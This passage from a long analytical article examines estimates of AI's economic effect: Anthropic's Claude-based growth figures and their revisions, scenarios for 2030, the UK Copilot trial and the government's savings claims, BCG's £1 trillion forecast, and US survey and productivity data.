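That test covers only software tasks, and only the time they take without AI. Nobody has checked the minutes that users spent with Claude. Claude has only the transcript, so it can only guess how long people spend checking the answer, correcting it or coming back to it in another session. The researchers regard this as the most important gap in their method. If the average user spent another 18 minutes finishing the work outside the chat, the time saving would be 60 percent instead of 80, and the growth estimate would fall from 1.8 points to about 1.

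The calculation also applies each saving to every instance of a task in the economy. A teacher may ask Claude for help only with the lessons it can plan well and write the others alone, but the calculation counts time saved on all of them. Some of the conversations were not work. The November study did not separate jobs from homework, so it could count a student's question about an essay as a gain in a teacher's productivity. The company's next report found that most of the use it had classified as education was help with coursework and with writing teaching materials.

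### Failed answers

The next report, *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026), came out in January 2026. It repeated the calculation with a million chats and a million records from the API, which companies use to build Claude into their own software.

The larger sample had ten times as many chats, so many more rare tasks turned up. Counting every task that appeared at least 15 times would have raised the estimate from 1.8 points a year to about 5, though neither Claude nor the economy had changed. Appel and colleagues used a cut-off of 200 appearances, and they explain in a footnote that they chose it because it reproduces the earlier 1.8. The agreement between the two reports is therefore not evidence that the figure is right.

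The researchers then adjusted for failed answers by multiplying each task's gain by Claude's success rate, which Claude itself judged from the transcripts. It put the rate in chats at 70 percent for the simplest requests and 66 percent for college-level ones. In the API records, the rate was about 60 percent for tasks that would take a person less than an hour and 45 percent for tasks of five hours or more. The adjustment cut the estimate to 1.2 percentage points a year for chats and 1.0 for the API. The Decoder's headline, *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half after analyzing Claude's real-world failure rates*, roughly fits the API result, but the chat estimate fell by only a third.

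Even the lower figures may be too high, because multiplying by the success rate assumes that failed answers waste no time. Suppose an hour's work takes 12 minutes with Claude, but a third of the answers are useless and the person has to do those tasks by hand. The average time is then 12 + 20 = 32 minutes, a saving of 47 percent, which would lower the growth estimate to about 0.7 points. Appel and colleagues' adjustment suits people who know beforehand which parts of a task Claude will get right and use it only for those.

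### Ten tasks, five of them faster

The formula is also less reliable when savings are as large as 80 percent. Suppose a job consists of ten one-hour tasks, all of which are needed for each finished product. If AI cuts the time for five of them by 80 percent, those five take one hour in total and the other five still take five hours. The job then takes 6 hours instead of 10, so output per hour rises by 67 percent.

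Hulten's theorem gives 0.5 × 1.61 = 0.80 for the same job, which corresponds to a rise of 124 percent. Because it holds cost shares fixed, the theorem describes someone who does five times as many of the fast tasks and finds customers who value the extra. For small savings the two methods hardly differ:

| Time saving on five of the ten tasks | Output per hour, fixed proportions | Output per hour, Hulten's theorem |
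|---|---|---|
| 20% | +11% | +12% |
| 50% | +33% | +41% |
| 80% | +67% | +124% |
| 95% | +90% | +347% |

If the tasks must be done in fixed proportions, the productivity gain can't exceed 100 percent, even if AI does its five tasks instantly, because the other five still take five hours.

Appel and colleagues tested how much this matters for their estimate by varying how easily tasks within each occupation can substitute for one another, using the same kind of formula that Demirer and colleagues used for software. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the formula gives the same 67 percent as the ten-task example, since $[0.5 \times 5^{-1} + 0.5]^{-1} = 1.67$. An elasticity of 1 gives Hulten's 124 percent.

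| Version of the estimate | Chats, points a year | API, points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Hulten's theorem, every answer succeeds | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Failed answers counted | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Bottlenecks (elasticity 0.5) | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Failed answers and bottlenecks | 0.8 | 0.6 |

If people could instead shift easily towards the tasks that AI speeds up, with an elasticity of 1.5, the first row would rise to between 2.2 and 2.6. So the growth estimate varies fourfold depending on the success rate and the elasticity, and the conversations contain no information about the elasticity.

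Most economists who study the question put the elasticity below 1. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) calls tasks "weak links" because the scarcest one limits total output. Its evidence includes the share of US business income that goes to computers, which peaked at about 4.3 percent around 2000 and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even though computing power has grown enormously. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have bought so much more of it that its share rose. Studies of how easily machines in general replace workers also suggest a value below 1, and Jones and Tonetti settle on 0.3.

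They then ask what would happen if AI became infinitely productive at a fixed part of the economy. If that part has a share $s$ of GDP and everything else stays the same, output rises by the factor

$$\frac{Y_{\text{new}}}{Y} = \left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

where $\sigma$ is the elasticity. Perfect, unlimited software, at 2 percent of GDP, would add about 2 percent to output with an elasticity of 0.5 and less than 1 percent with 0.3. Doing a third of all work, roughly half of what people are paid for, would add 18 percent. Anthropic's original 1.8 points a year compounds to about 20 percent over the decade, from the chatbots of 2025 working five times as fast as people on a ninth of the work.

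Jones and Tonetti's 18 percent is low partly because they assume that people who no longer have to do the automated third add nothing to the other two thirds, whereas in the ten-task example the time saved goes into making more of the product. The result is also very sensitive to the elasticity, with a gain of 50 percent at 0.5 and 238 percent at 0.75. But the direction is clear, and *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the everyday version of the argument, which is that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, and its user is not 100 million times as productive.

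### Three scenarios for 2030

The same Jones, a Stanford economist, joined McCrory and three others on Anthropic's next attempt, which drops most of the savings estimated from conversations. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by the Anthropic Institute in September, models the US economy up to 2030 under three sets of assumptions, without assigning probabilities to them.

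| Input | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks within AI's reach, share of all work | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for those tasks | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| All work done with AI (the product) | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35–57% | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| AI uses that replace the worker | | 50% | 75% | 90% |
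| New human tasks per automated task | | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

Some evidence supports the figures in the first column. The 14 percent comes from a measure Anthropic built by combining ratings of what AI could do with records of what people use Claude for at work, so it uses data from one company's chatbot to represent all chatbots. No survey measures the 10 percent directly. The researchers started from a Census Bureau survey in which 18 percent of firms, employing 32 percent of workers, used AI in late 2025. They chose a lower figure because firms that use AI do so for few of their tasks.

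Anthropic's own economists used gains of 35 to 57 percent, which reflect trials and the experience of leading firms, instead of the November figure. Korinek and colleagues note that these gains are about a quarter of the gain estimated from Claude conversations (0.30 to 0.45 in logarithms, against 1.6). Even the extreme case reaches only half of that estimate by 2030.

The figures in the 2030 columns are assumptions, some of which the researchers tied to evidence: the tasks within AI's reach span the range in Eloundou and colleagues' ratings, users already hand over the whole task in about half of Claude chats, and the US economy created about one new task for every two it automated over the 30 years to 2017. No comparable evidence supports the adoption figures. In the extreme case, the share of all work done with AI has to rise 21-fold in three and a half years.

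### How the model gets from tasks to GDP and jobs

The substantial case starts with the familiar multiplication of labour's share, tasks within reach, use and gain: 0.60 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, so TFP rises by about 3 percent. Dividing by labour's share, the usual conversion, would give about 5 percent more output, but the model's figure is 8.3 percent. The extra output comes from AI taking over tasks, because firms need more capital to do those tasks and the workers who used to do them go on to produce something else. The capital stock ends up 14 percent larger than it would have been.

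| In 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP above the path without AI | 0 | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth in the last year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| TFP above the path without AI | 0 | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

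Cognitive workers here are people in management, professional, sales and office jobs, who make up 62 percent of the workforce. In the extreme case, their wages are 11.5 percent lower than they would have been without AI, while wages in all other jobs are 34 percent higher because firms compete for people whose work AI cannot do. Total pay barely changes, and nearly all of the additional GDP goes to the owners of capital.

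The results also depend heavily on how quickly firms can add capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that a 1 percent rise in the rental price of capital brings in 3 percent more of it. They admit that five years of saving at past rates would supply less than this, but they reason that investors around the world can finance data centres and builders can finish them in a year or two. If capital responds only a third as strongly, the extreme case adds 21 percent to GDP instead of 32, and average wages end up 9 percent below the path without AI instead of 10 percent above it.

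The other is how fast wages adjust. In the extreme case, if cognitive wages fell at once to whatever level kept people in work, unemployment among these workers would be 2.6 percent, but their wages would be 42 percent lower. If wages hardly moved, unemployment would be 24 percent. The 17.9 percent in the table depends on the assumption that wages close half the gap each year, and the researchers say there is no agreed figure for the speed of adjustment.

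The model also leaves out robots, recessions and the loss of spending by people who lose their jobs. AI's help with research adds less than 1 percent to productivity by 2030 in every scenario. Anthropic's public summary, *What will our economic future look like?*, describes the extreme case as probably the result of AI systems that improve themselves. Korinek and colleagues include the effect of that process in the 123 percent gain they assume, rather than having the model generate it.

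They compare the modest case with Acemoglu's forecast, and the substantial one with those of Goldman Sachs, McKinsey, Aghion and Bunel, and Penn Wharton, but the matches are loose. The modest case reaches a GDP gain by 2030 that takes ten years in Acemoglu's highest variant, 1.56 percent. Penn Wharton's forecast of 1.5 percent by 2035 is much closer to the modest case than to the substantial case's 8.3 percent.

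Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults about how capable AI will be, how much people will use it and how much time it will save. When they put the answers into the model, the median GDP gain was 8.6 percent, almost the same as in the substantial scenario. The results are close partly because the researchers used that scenario's values for everything the survey did not ask about. Only 3,259 people answered all the questions the calculation needed.

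### Anthropic's interest in the figures

Anthropic sells Claude, so it gains if companies and investors believe that AI will greatly raise productivity. For the November estimate, it supplied the conversations, the model that judged them and the researchers who totalled the results. Outsiders cannot read the transcripts, though the company publishes its prompts and totals by task. The study appears under the company's name and has no separate statement of interests.

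Korinek and colleagues state that their views are not necessarily Anthropic's and that they used Claude as a research and writing assistant. They thank Acemoglu, among others, for comments on an earlier version. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) identifies Korinek and McCrory as Anthropic economists and quotes McCrory saying that the scenarios "are not predetermined".

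Anthropic has handled its growth estimate better than its incentives would suggest. Within ten weeks, its researchers published a cut from 1.8 points to about 1, with the footnote about the cut-off, and they then based the scenarios on much smaller gains per task. They have also put the scenario model online, as the MIT Stone Center did with Acemoglu's formula, so readers can change any input they doubt.

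## British figures: from minutes saved to billions of pounds

Anthropic had Claude estimate how much time its users saved, while the British government asked users to estimate their own savings. From 30 September to 31 December 2024, the Government Digital Service, which builds shared technology for departments, gave 20,000 public employees Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant inside Word, Outlook, Teams and other Office programs. It is a different product from GitHub Copilot. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), the service's report on the trial, puts the average saving at 26 minutes a day. Ministers also quote figures of £45 billion a year for public services and £47 billion a year for the whole economy, but neither comes from this trial.

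### The 26 minutes

Towards the end of the trial, 7,115 users answered a survey in which they estimated how much time they saved each day, choosing from ranges that ran from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The analysts took the middle of each range, counted the top one as 60 minutes and averaged the results. About 17 percent had noticed no clear saving, and more than a third put theirs above half an hour.

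The trial had no control group, so users had to guess how long the same work would have taken without Copilot, and programmers have both overestimated and underestimated AI's effect on their work. Respondents were also keener on Copilot than other licence holders. Only 2 percent of them had never used it, while about a fifth of all licence holders had not used it in the previous month. If that fifth saved no time, the average saving across all 20,000 falls to about 21 minutes.

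The UK government's press release, *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly 2 weeks*, says the 26-minute average covers all 20,000 people. It converts this into nearly two working weeks per person per year and 1,130 full working years for the whole group. These two figures are inconsistent. The trial report gives 13 days a year, which produces the 1,130 (20,000 × 13 ÷ 230 working days). But 13 working days are 2.6 working weeks, so somebody probably read them as calendar days. The 1,130 is also more precise than the data justify, since it comes from people ticking ranges on a form.

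### One department's own evaluation

The Department for Business and Trade, one of the twelve organisations in the trial, evaluated its own 1,000 licences. About 70 percent had gone to volunteers and the rest to staff picked at random. *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) relies mainly on diaries. For one week, users listed each task they did with Copilot, how long it took, and how long they thought it would have taken without it. The evaluators got 300 usable diaries covering 1,424 tasks.

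They then made a correction that the larger survey did not, counting time as lost if someone threw the output away or did the task only because Copilot was there. This cut the average saving on data analysis from 2 hours per task to 0.6, and on generating images from 1.5 hours to minus 0.5. Drafting documents kept the largest saving, at 1.3 hours.

Multiplying the savings by the number of tasks gives nearly an hour a day per respondent before the correction and about 24 minutes after it. The two evaluations therefore agree closely on how much time users believed they had saved, but differ on what that time achieved. The department's evaluators found no robust evidence that the savings had raised productivity, and colleagues without Copilot had noticed no improvement. The evaluators say that measuring productivity was not a main aim and that they collected little data on it, so the finding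 is only weak evidence that there was no effect. Some interviewees said they used the time for policy work, and others for training or a lunchtime walk.

The evaluators also watched eleven people do short tasks, six with Copilot and five without:

| Task | Minutes with Copilot | Minutes without | Accuracy with (out of 5) | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
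| Writing emails | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Making slides | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Eleven people are too few to establish the size of any effect. But Copilot users finished the slides much sooner and made far more mistakes, and a question about minutes saved would miss those mistakes.

### What 26 minutes is worth

The UK government's *Digital and Data Benefits framework* (2026), guidance for officials writing business cases, recommends multiplying the time saved by average pay. It puts £1.1 billion at 5.3 percent of Civil Service salaries, which implies a pay bill of about £20.8 billion. Verdict gives the size of the Civil Service as a little over 500,000 people, so average pay is roughly £41,500. With a working day of 7.4 hours:

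26 minutes × 230 days ≈ 100 hours a year

£41,500 ÷ (230 × 7.4 hours) ≈ £24.40 an hour

100 hours × £24.40 = £2,440 per person

£2,440 × 500,000 people ≈ £1.2 billion a year

The £1.2 billion is the value of the time saved, assuming that everyone saves as much as the survey respondents reported and that an hour saved is worth an hour's pay. The Government Digital Service could not establish how people spent that time.

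Turning the time saved into a budget saving also assumes that the pay bill falls. Seventeen people who each save 26 minutes a day free up one post, but only if a manager can combine the saved time and leave the post empty. Across the Civil Service, that would mean about 29,000 fewer posts. The government must also pay for the software. At the list price Verdict quotes, £277.20 a user, licences for everyone would cost about £140 million a year. Three well-used minutes a day per user would cover that.

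The £1.2 billion would not necessarily raise GDP. Much of central government sells nothing, so national statisticians measure a good deal of its output by what it costs. If the same staff do better work for the same pay, that part of GDP does not change, however much the public benefits. If the government cuts the posts, GDP rises only when the people who held them produce something elsewhere. Even counted in full, £1.2 billion is a one-time gain of about 0.04 percent of GDP.

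The framework has a larger estimate of its own, £6.3 billion a year for the Civil Service, made up of the £1.1 billion in lower costs and £5.2 billion in productivity gains. To produce it, the Government Digital Service had a language model read 200,000 job descriptions and score how far current AI tools could help with or take over each of 1.5 million tasks. The scores measure what AI could do, not how much civil servants use it. The framework equates the £5.2 billion with 5.2 million working hours, which would make a civil servant's hour worth £1,000, so one of the figures must be wrong. The 5.2 million may have been meant as weeks, since £1,000 is closer to a week's pay.

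The same document cites the customer support, writing and coding experiments as trials that "have proven" large gains, but the method it describes for calculating the £6.3 billion does not use their results.

### The £45 billion for public services

The then Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *State of digital government review* (2025) gave the £45 billion figure in January 2025, five months before the Copilot results. The Stack's *HMG sees “£45 billion jackpot” if it gets IT right* reports that the consultancy Bain & Co. delivered the review. The figure is an estimate of the yearly savings and productivity benefits from "full potential digitisation" of public services, so it assumes complete use. It includes benefits from simplifying processes and moving paper forms online, as well as from AI.

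A minister later gave the breakdown in a written answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2025): £36 billion from automating routine tasks, £4 billion from moving services online and £6 billion from reducing fraud. These add up to £46 billion, which differs from the published total, presumably because of rounding. Officials had analysed the Civil Service and scaled the result up to the whole public sector.

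Computer Weekly's *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target* reports more details from a letter by another minister, Feryal Clark. The earlier analysis covered central government, the NHS and the police, and its £36 billion was the cautious end of a range that reached £72 billion. Using the higher figure raises the total to £82 billion, which probably explains why the review calls its £45 billion "4-7% of public sector spend". Clark gave no date for the benefits to arrive. She also wrote that AI could cut the current baseline spend by 31 percent. The 26 minutes a day that Copilot users reported saving are under 6 percent of a working day, less than a fifth of Clark's percentage.

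Most of the £45 billion is therefore freed time, which the government counted as a benefit whether or not it produces cash savings. When asked what proportion would be cashable, the minister said only that it was "sizable". A government press release nevertheless compared the £45 billion with the cost of running every primary school for a year, which makes sense only if the savings are cash. Laura Gilbert, the government's former head of AI, told MPs that the method was "perfectly good" but also "a guess".

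The 2025 Spending Review left out the £45 billion. Asked why, a Treasury minister called it a long-term estimate of potential benefits, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025). The IFS, an independent institute that studies public finances, puts the efficiency gains the government does plan in public services at almost £14 billion by 2028–29, from all sources, not only technology. In *Rewiring the state* (2026), the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee named hype as one of four barriers to digital government. Its example was the unsupported £45 billion figure, according to a summary by Beyond the Vote.

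### The £47 billion for the whole economy

The government published the similar-looking £47 billion figure in the same month, with its AI Opportunities Action Plan. The figure is based on an International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimate that AI could raise productivity by as much as 1.5 percentage points a year if "fully embraced". Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI-fuelled industrial strategy* reports that the gains could be worth "up to an average £47bn" each year over a decade.

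The £47 billion figure is arithmetically correct but easy to misread. British GDP is about £2.9 trillion, and 1.5 percent of that is £43.5 billion. As the economy grows, the same 1.5 percent is worth nearly £50 billion by the tenth year, and the average over ten years is £47 billion. But each year's gain adds to the previous ones, so after a decade the economy would be about 16 percent larger, or some £465 billion a year. Reading £47 billion as the total yearly benefit by then understates the IMF's estimate by a factor of ten.

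That case is very optimistic. It assumes full adoption, and 1.5 points is above the 1.3-point top of the OECD's range for highly exposed G7 countries. An earlier official text, preserved on the OECD's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* page, was more cautious, saying that the effect depended on how AI developed and spread, and could come gradually. The IMF's *United Kingdom* (2026) likewise treats digital infrastructure, finance, skills and clear regulation as critical conditions.

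### Boston Consulting Group's £1 trillion

In June 2026 the consultancy Boston Consulting Group (BCG) estimated that AI could add a cumulative £1 trillion to UK output over the ten years from 2027 to 2036. *The UK's £1 Trillion AI Opportunity Depends on Getting Adoption Right* (Ruparel, Rulf and colleagues, 2026) gives the figure, and BCG's *AI Productivity Model Methodology Note* gives the calculation.

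BCG multiplies the OECD team's three factors for each of 19 industries. With the standard gain of 15 percent, exposure of, say, 30 percent and a rise of 68 points in adoption, an industry works out as follows:

0.15 × 0.30 × 0.68 = 0.031

Total factor productivity rises by 3.1 percent, and dividing this by a labour share of 0.57 gives a 5.4 percent rise in labour productivity. In the first of BCG's three scenarios, every industry uses off-the-shelf tools. In the second, six industries also use custom tools and reorganise their work around them, and in the third, twelve do.

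| Scenario | Labour productivity, points a year | Sum of extra GDP, 2027–36 | Extra GDP in 2036 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-the-shelf tools | 0.3 | £400 billion | about £80 billion |
| Custom tools in 6 industries | 0.7 | £900 billion | about £175 billion |
| Custom tools in 12 industries | 0.8 | £1 trillion | about £195 billion |

The last column follows from BCG's adoption curve, which gives only about five years' worth of the full gain over the ten years. The trillion sounds enormous mainly because it is a ten-year total. It amounts to about 0.46 percentage points of TFP growth a year, which is within the OECD's range and below Aghion and Bunel's 0.68.

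Some of BCG's choices lower its estimate and others raise it. The 15 percent figure is half the OECD's 30 percent. It is the average of 15 results for everyday work such as email and scheduling, which ranged from 2.5 to 45.9 percent. Where BCG had evidence for a particular industry, it used that instead, drawing on 90 results from academic trials and its own client work. The three experiments are among its sources, so they do contribute to this forecast. But when a source gave a range of gains, BCG used the highest figure. Its client results may also be affected by publication bias.

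BCG's boldest assumption is that AI adoption will rise from 8 percent of firms in 2026 to 76 percent in 2036, on a curve modelled on the spread of the internet among British businesses. The OECD's fastest path reaches 60 percent after ten years. BCG's curve also uses different measures for its start and its ceiling. The 8 percent is the share of firms that process data with machine learning, which BCG chose as a measure of serious use, while the ceiling is based on firms that simply had the internet. About 35 percent of British firms already use AI in some form. Starting the same curve there leaves 53 points of growth instead of 68, which cuts every result by more than a fifth. On the OECD's medium path, which reaches 40 percent, the 0.8 points would fall below 0.4.

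Like the OECD team, BCG counts time saved one for one as TFP, assuming that people use it productively in the same job. Multiplying the time saved by labour's share first, as Acemoglu does, would reduce the 0.8 points to 0.46 and the £1 trillion to about £570 billion.

In the first scenario, the note counts only the two most exposed groups of occupations, while the article by Ruparel and colleagues counts three. The £400 billion figure can match only one of these counts.

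The study seems to be BCG's own work rather than a commission, since its in-house Centre for Growth published it. BCG advises companies on the kind of deep, custom adoption that accounts for £500 to £600 billion of the trillion. Ruparel and colleagues do, however, state that the result is not a GDP forecast and leaves out the costs of adjusting. It also leaves out any improvement in AI after 2026, which could make the figure too low. They concede that British data so far show no clear link between productivity growth and the use of AI.

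## What surveys and national statistics show so far

The United States has better evidence than Britain on whether AI has begun to raise output. It has a quarterly survey of workers, several surveys of executives and a long official productivity series. By mid-2026, American workers reported time savings equal to about 2 percent of all working hours. Most executives still reported no effect on their firms, and economists disagree about whether the official figures show an effect.

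### Hours that workers say they save

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have surveyed American adults aged 18 to 64 every quarter since August 2024. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) describes the first round as the first nationally representative US survey of generative AI use. Respondents who used generative AI for their job in the previous week estimate how many more hours the same work would have taken without it, choosing from brackets from under one hour to more than four. The St. Louis Federal Reserve publishes a data series from the survey on FRED, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, which counts everyone else as saving no time.

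In November 2024, a fifth of generative AI users said they had saved four hours or more that week, as did a third of daily users (ITIF, 2025). The average reported saving was 5.4 percent of users' hours, or about 2.2 hours in a forty-hour week. Users did roughly a quarter of all work, so the saving across the whole workforce was 1.4 percent. From this, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025) estimated in *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* that productivity was 1.1 percent higher, which amounts to counting each saved hour as about four fifths of an hour's output. The estimate assumes that people spend the saved time producing something, and the researchers acknowledge that some may take it as leisure.

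The time saved has since grown to 2.2 percent of all working hours in the second quarter of 2026. At the same four-fifths ratio, productivity would be about 1.7 percent higher. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that 39.2 percent of workers used generative AI for work in a given week, up from 28.2 percent in the third quarter of 2024. Workers used it during 6.3 percent of all working hours, up from 4.1 percent.

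These figures also imply that AI saves 26 percent of the time on assisted work, since work that now takes 6.3 hours would have taken 8.5 without it. That is almost exactly the average saving in the writing and support experiments. The same calculation for late 2024 also gives about a quarter, so the total saving grew because people used AI more, not because it saved more time per task. Better models may still have helped in ways the survey misses, since it puts everyone who saved more than four hours in the same top bracket.

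Self-reports remain the weak point, as programmers' wrong guesses about their own speed showed. People may also forget to subtract the time they spend checking AI output. *Does AI Really Boost Productivity?* (Hazan, 2026) cites a study by the software company Workday, which found that reviewing and correcting AI output takes up 37 to 40 percent of the time it seems to save. If the survey's respondents left out all of that checking time, the true saving would be about 1.3 percent of hours.

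### What executives report

Between November 2025 and January 2026, central banks and a university surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* reports that 69 percent of the businesses used AI, but over 80 percent saw no effect on productivity or employment in the previous three years, according to Imas. The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and a quarter never used it. They expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, a little under half a point a year.

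In a second survey, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 750 executives, mostly finance chiefs, about AI's effect on revenue and staffing. The answers imply that AI raised revenue per worker in 2025 by about 0.8 percent in finance and high-skill services and 0.4 percent in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services. Their paper, *AI, Productivity, and Work*, describes adoption as widespread but shallow and finds that executives perceive larger gains than the revenue figures support.

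The two surveys are compatible. If 10 percent of firms gain 5 percent and the rest gain nothing, the average gain is half a percent, and 90 percent of firms will correctly report no effect.

Baslandze and colleagues also found that the gains came mainly from new products and reaching customers better, and much less from cutting costs. The four-factor chain counts only cheaper tasks, so it would miss most of these gains. But revenue can overstate the gain to the economy, since a firm that uses AI to win customers may be taking them from a competitor.

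### Official productivity growth and its revisions

Output per hour at US nonfarm businesses rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). The rise during the quarter itself was about 0.9 percent, which would add up to 3.6 percent if it continued for a full year. Productivity was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier, according to the title of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

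The August edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that productivity has grown 2.1 percent a year since the end of 2019. That is faster than the 1.5 percent of the previous business cycle, which began with the financial crisis, but no faster than the average since 1947.

Imas had written that the gains seen in experiments had not yet reached the national figures, but in March 2026 he saw signs that they had. He changed his view because the Bureau of Labor Statistics, in its release that month, lowered its figures for hours worked in every quarter from the second of 2024 to the third of 2025 and left output unchanged, which raised output per hour. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, had also been sceptical, but he now agreed with Erik Brynjolfsson, who had announced an AI take-off in the Financial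 Times in February.

Later revisions have taken back some of that evidence:

| Quarter | Earlier estimate, annual rate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| Q4 2025 | 2.8% | 1.6% |
| Q1 2026 | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| Q2 2026 | 1.4% | 2.1% |

24/7 Wall St.'s *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts* (2026) reports the last of these figures. The downward revision for the fourth quarter of 2025 matters most, because that was the latest quarter available when Imas and Furman changed their view. Statisticians halved their estimate of output growth in that quarter, from 2.6 to 1.3 percent. For the slightly broader business sector, this lowered estimated growth over the whole of 2025 from 2.8 to 2.5 percent.

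The timing also counts against a large AI effect. Business productivity grew at annual rates of 3.5 to 5 percent in the last three quarters of 2023, when few people used AI at work. It grew much more slowly from late 2025 to mid-2026, while AI agents were spreading. Quarterly figures vary for many reasons, but Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board also conclude that most of the pickup predates generative AI. They still think AI will probably have large and lasting effects eventually. A Kansas City Fed analysis, reported by Fortune (2026), found that a few industries account for most of the recent gains. This could be true whether or not AI had a large effect, since AI use is also concentrated in a few industries.

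By July 2026, Furman credited AI with about half a percentage point of productivity growth in total since 2019, according to Feng (2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Productivity rose by about 14 percent over that period, roughly 4 points more than it would have at the previous cycle's pace, so AI would account for about an eighth of the extra growth. Furman's estimate is less than a third of what the worker survey implies, and small enough that he and the Federal Reserve economists hardly disagree about the past, despite the different headlines.

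In Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026), economists attribute the strong productivity figures of late 2026 to strong consumer and business spending combined with weak hiring, so that output grew while total hours barely did. AI could be one reason for the weak hiring, but none of the economists mentions it.

### Data centres and chips

AI also affects the economy through what firms spend on it. A new data centre counts towards GDP while it is being built, whether or not it helps anyone work faster. Furman thinks AI still matters to the US economy mainly as a source of demand. Carollo and colleagues find that the AI boom has raised the prices of memory chips and other supplies enough to push up overall inflation.

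Even the effect on GDP is disputed. Hatzius of Goldman Sachs said AI investment had added "basically zero" to US growth in 2025. Imports could explain this, because GDP counts only what a country produces. If a $100 billion data centre contains $70 billion of imported chips, investment rises by $100 billion but GDP rises by only $30 billion.

Investment can also raise labour productivity without raising TFP, by giving each worker more equipment. Hazan cites calculations by Bontadini and colleagues in which software and AI-related capital account for half of US labour productivity growth between 2017 and 2024. That category includes a lot of ordinary software, so AI's share is smaller. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told Feng that TFP did not drive growth in 2024 and 2025 and had fallen in 2026. He said this before the strong third quarter, and TFP growth is the output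 growth left after subtracting the estimated contributions of labour and capital, so errors in those estimates affect it. If he is right, AI spending has so far shown up in the statistics as more capital rather than better use of it.

### What the statistics can miss

The business cycle can hide an AI effect on productivity or be mistaken for one, because firms adjust staff more slowly than output. In 2022 hours rose by 4 percent and output by 2.5 percent, so productivity fell. In 2024 hours stayed flat and output rose by 2.9 percent, so productivity rose by 3 percent. Furman tried to remove the effect of the cycle by measuring from one peak to the next, but nobody knows yet whether the latest quarter is a peak.

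Some benefits have no price, so GDP leaves them out. Imas describes a study of book publishing by Reimers and Waldfogel, which found that new releases tripled between 2022 and 2025 while average quality fell. They estimate that readers could still end up with 25 to 50 percent more consumer surplus, the value they get beyond what they pay, because there are more good books to choose from. Output per hour would include only the sales. The official output-per-hour series covers about 76 percent of GDP and excludes government and non-profit organisations, so time saved by nurses at a public hospital does not affect it.

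Measured productivity can also fall before it rises, a pattern economists call a J-curve. Suppose a firm of 100 people has five of them spend a year redesigning its work around AI. Their hours count, but the redesign does not count as output, so measured productivity falls by about 5 percent. It then rises if the redesign later lets everyone produce 10 percent more. Furman thinks some firms are in the early decline, most have not started using AI at scale, and perhaps 10 percent are already gaining a lot.

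The J-curve is plausible, and it matches what McElheran and colleagues found in American factories. But unless someone says how long the dip will last, the claim can't be tested, and forecasters can use it to explain any absence of gains, however long.

### Jobs

The clearest sign of an effect on employment comes from payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that by September 2025, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 15 to 16 percent relative to other workers. Employment of more experienced workers in those occupations held steady. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found a similar drop in junior jobs at firms that adopted generative AI, mostly because those firms hired fewer people.

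The cause is less clear. Frank and colleagues found that unemployment risk in exposed occupations began rising in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors replied that the effect they measured becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and they ruled out interest rates as the explanation. Both could be right if a slump came first and AI made it worse. For the labour market as a whole, Carollo and colleagues call the effects small and mixed, and Danish researchers found much the same for pay and hours. In July 2026 the Federal Reserve's chair, Kevin Warsh, told Congress that AI had not displaced workers so far.

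### Which forecasts the evidence can test

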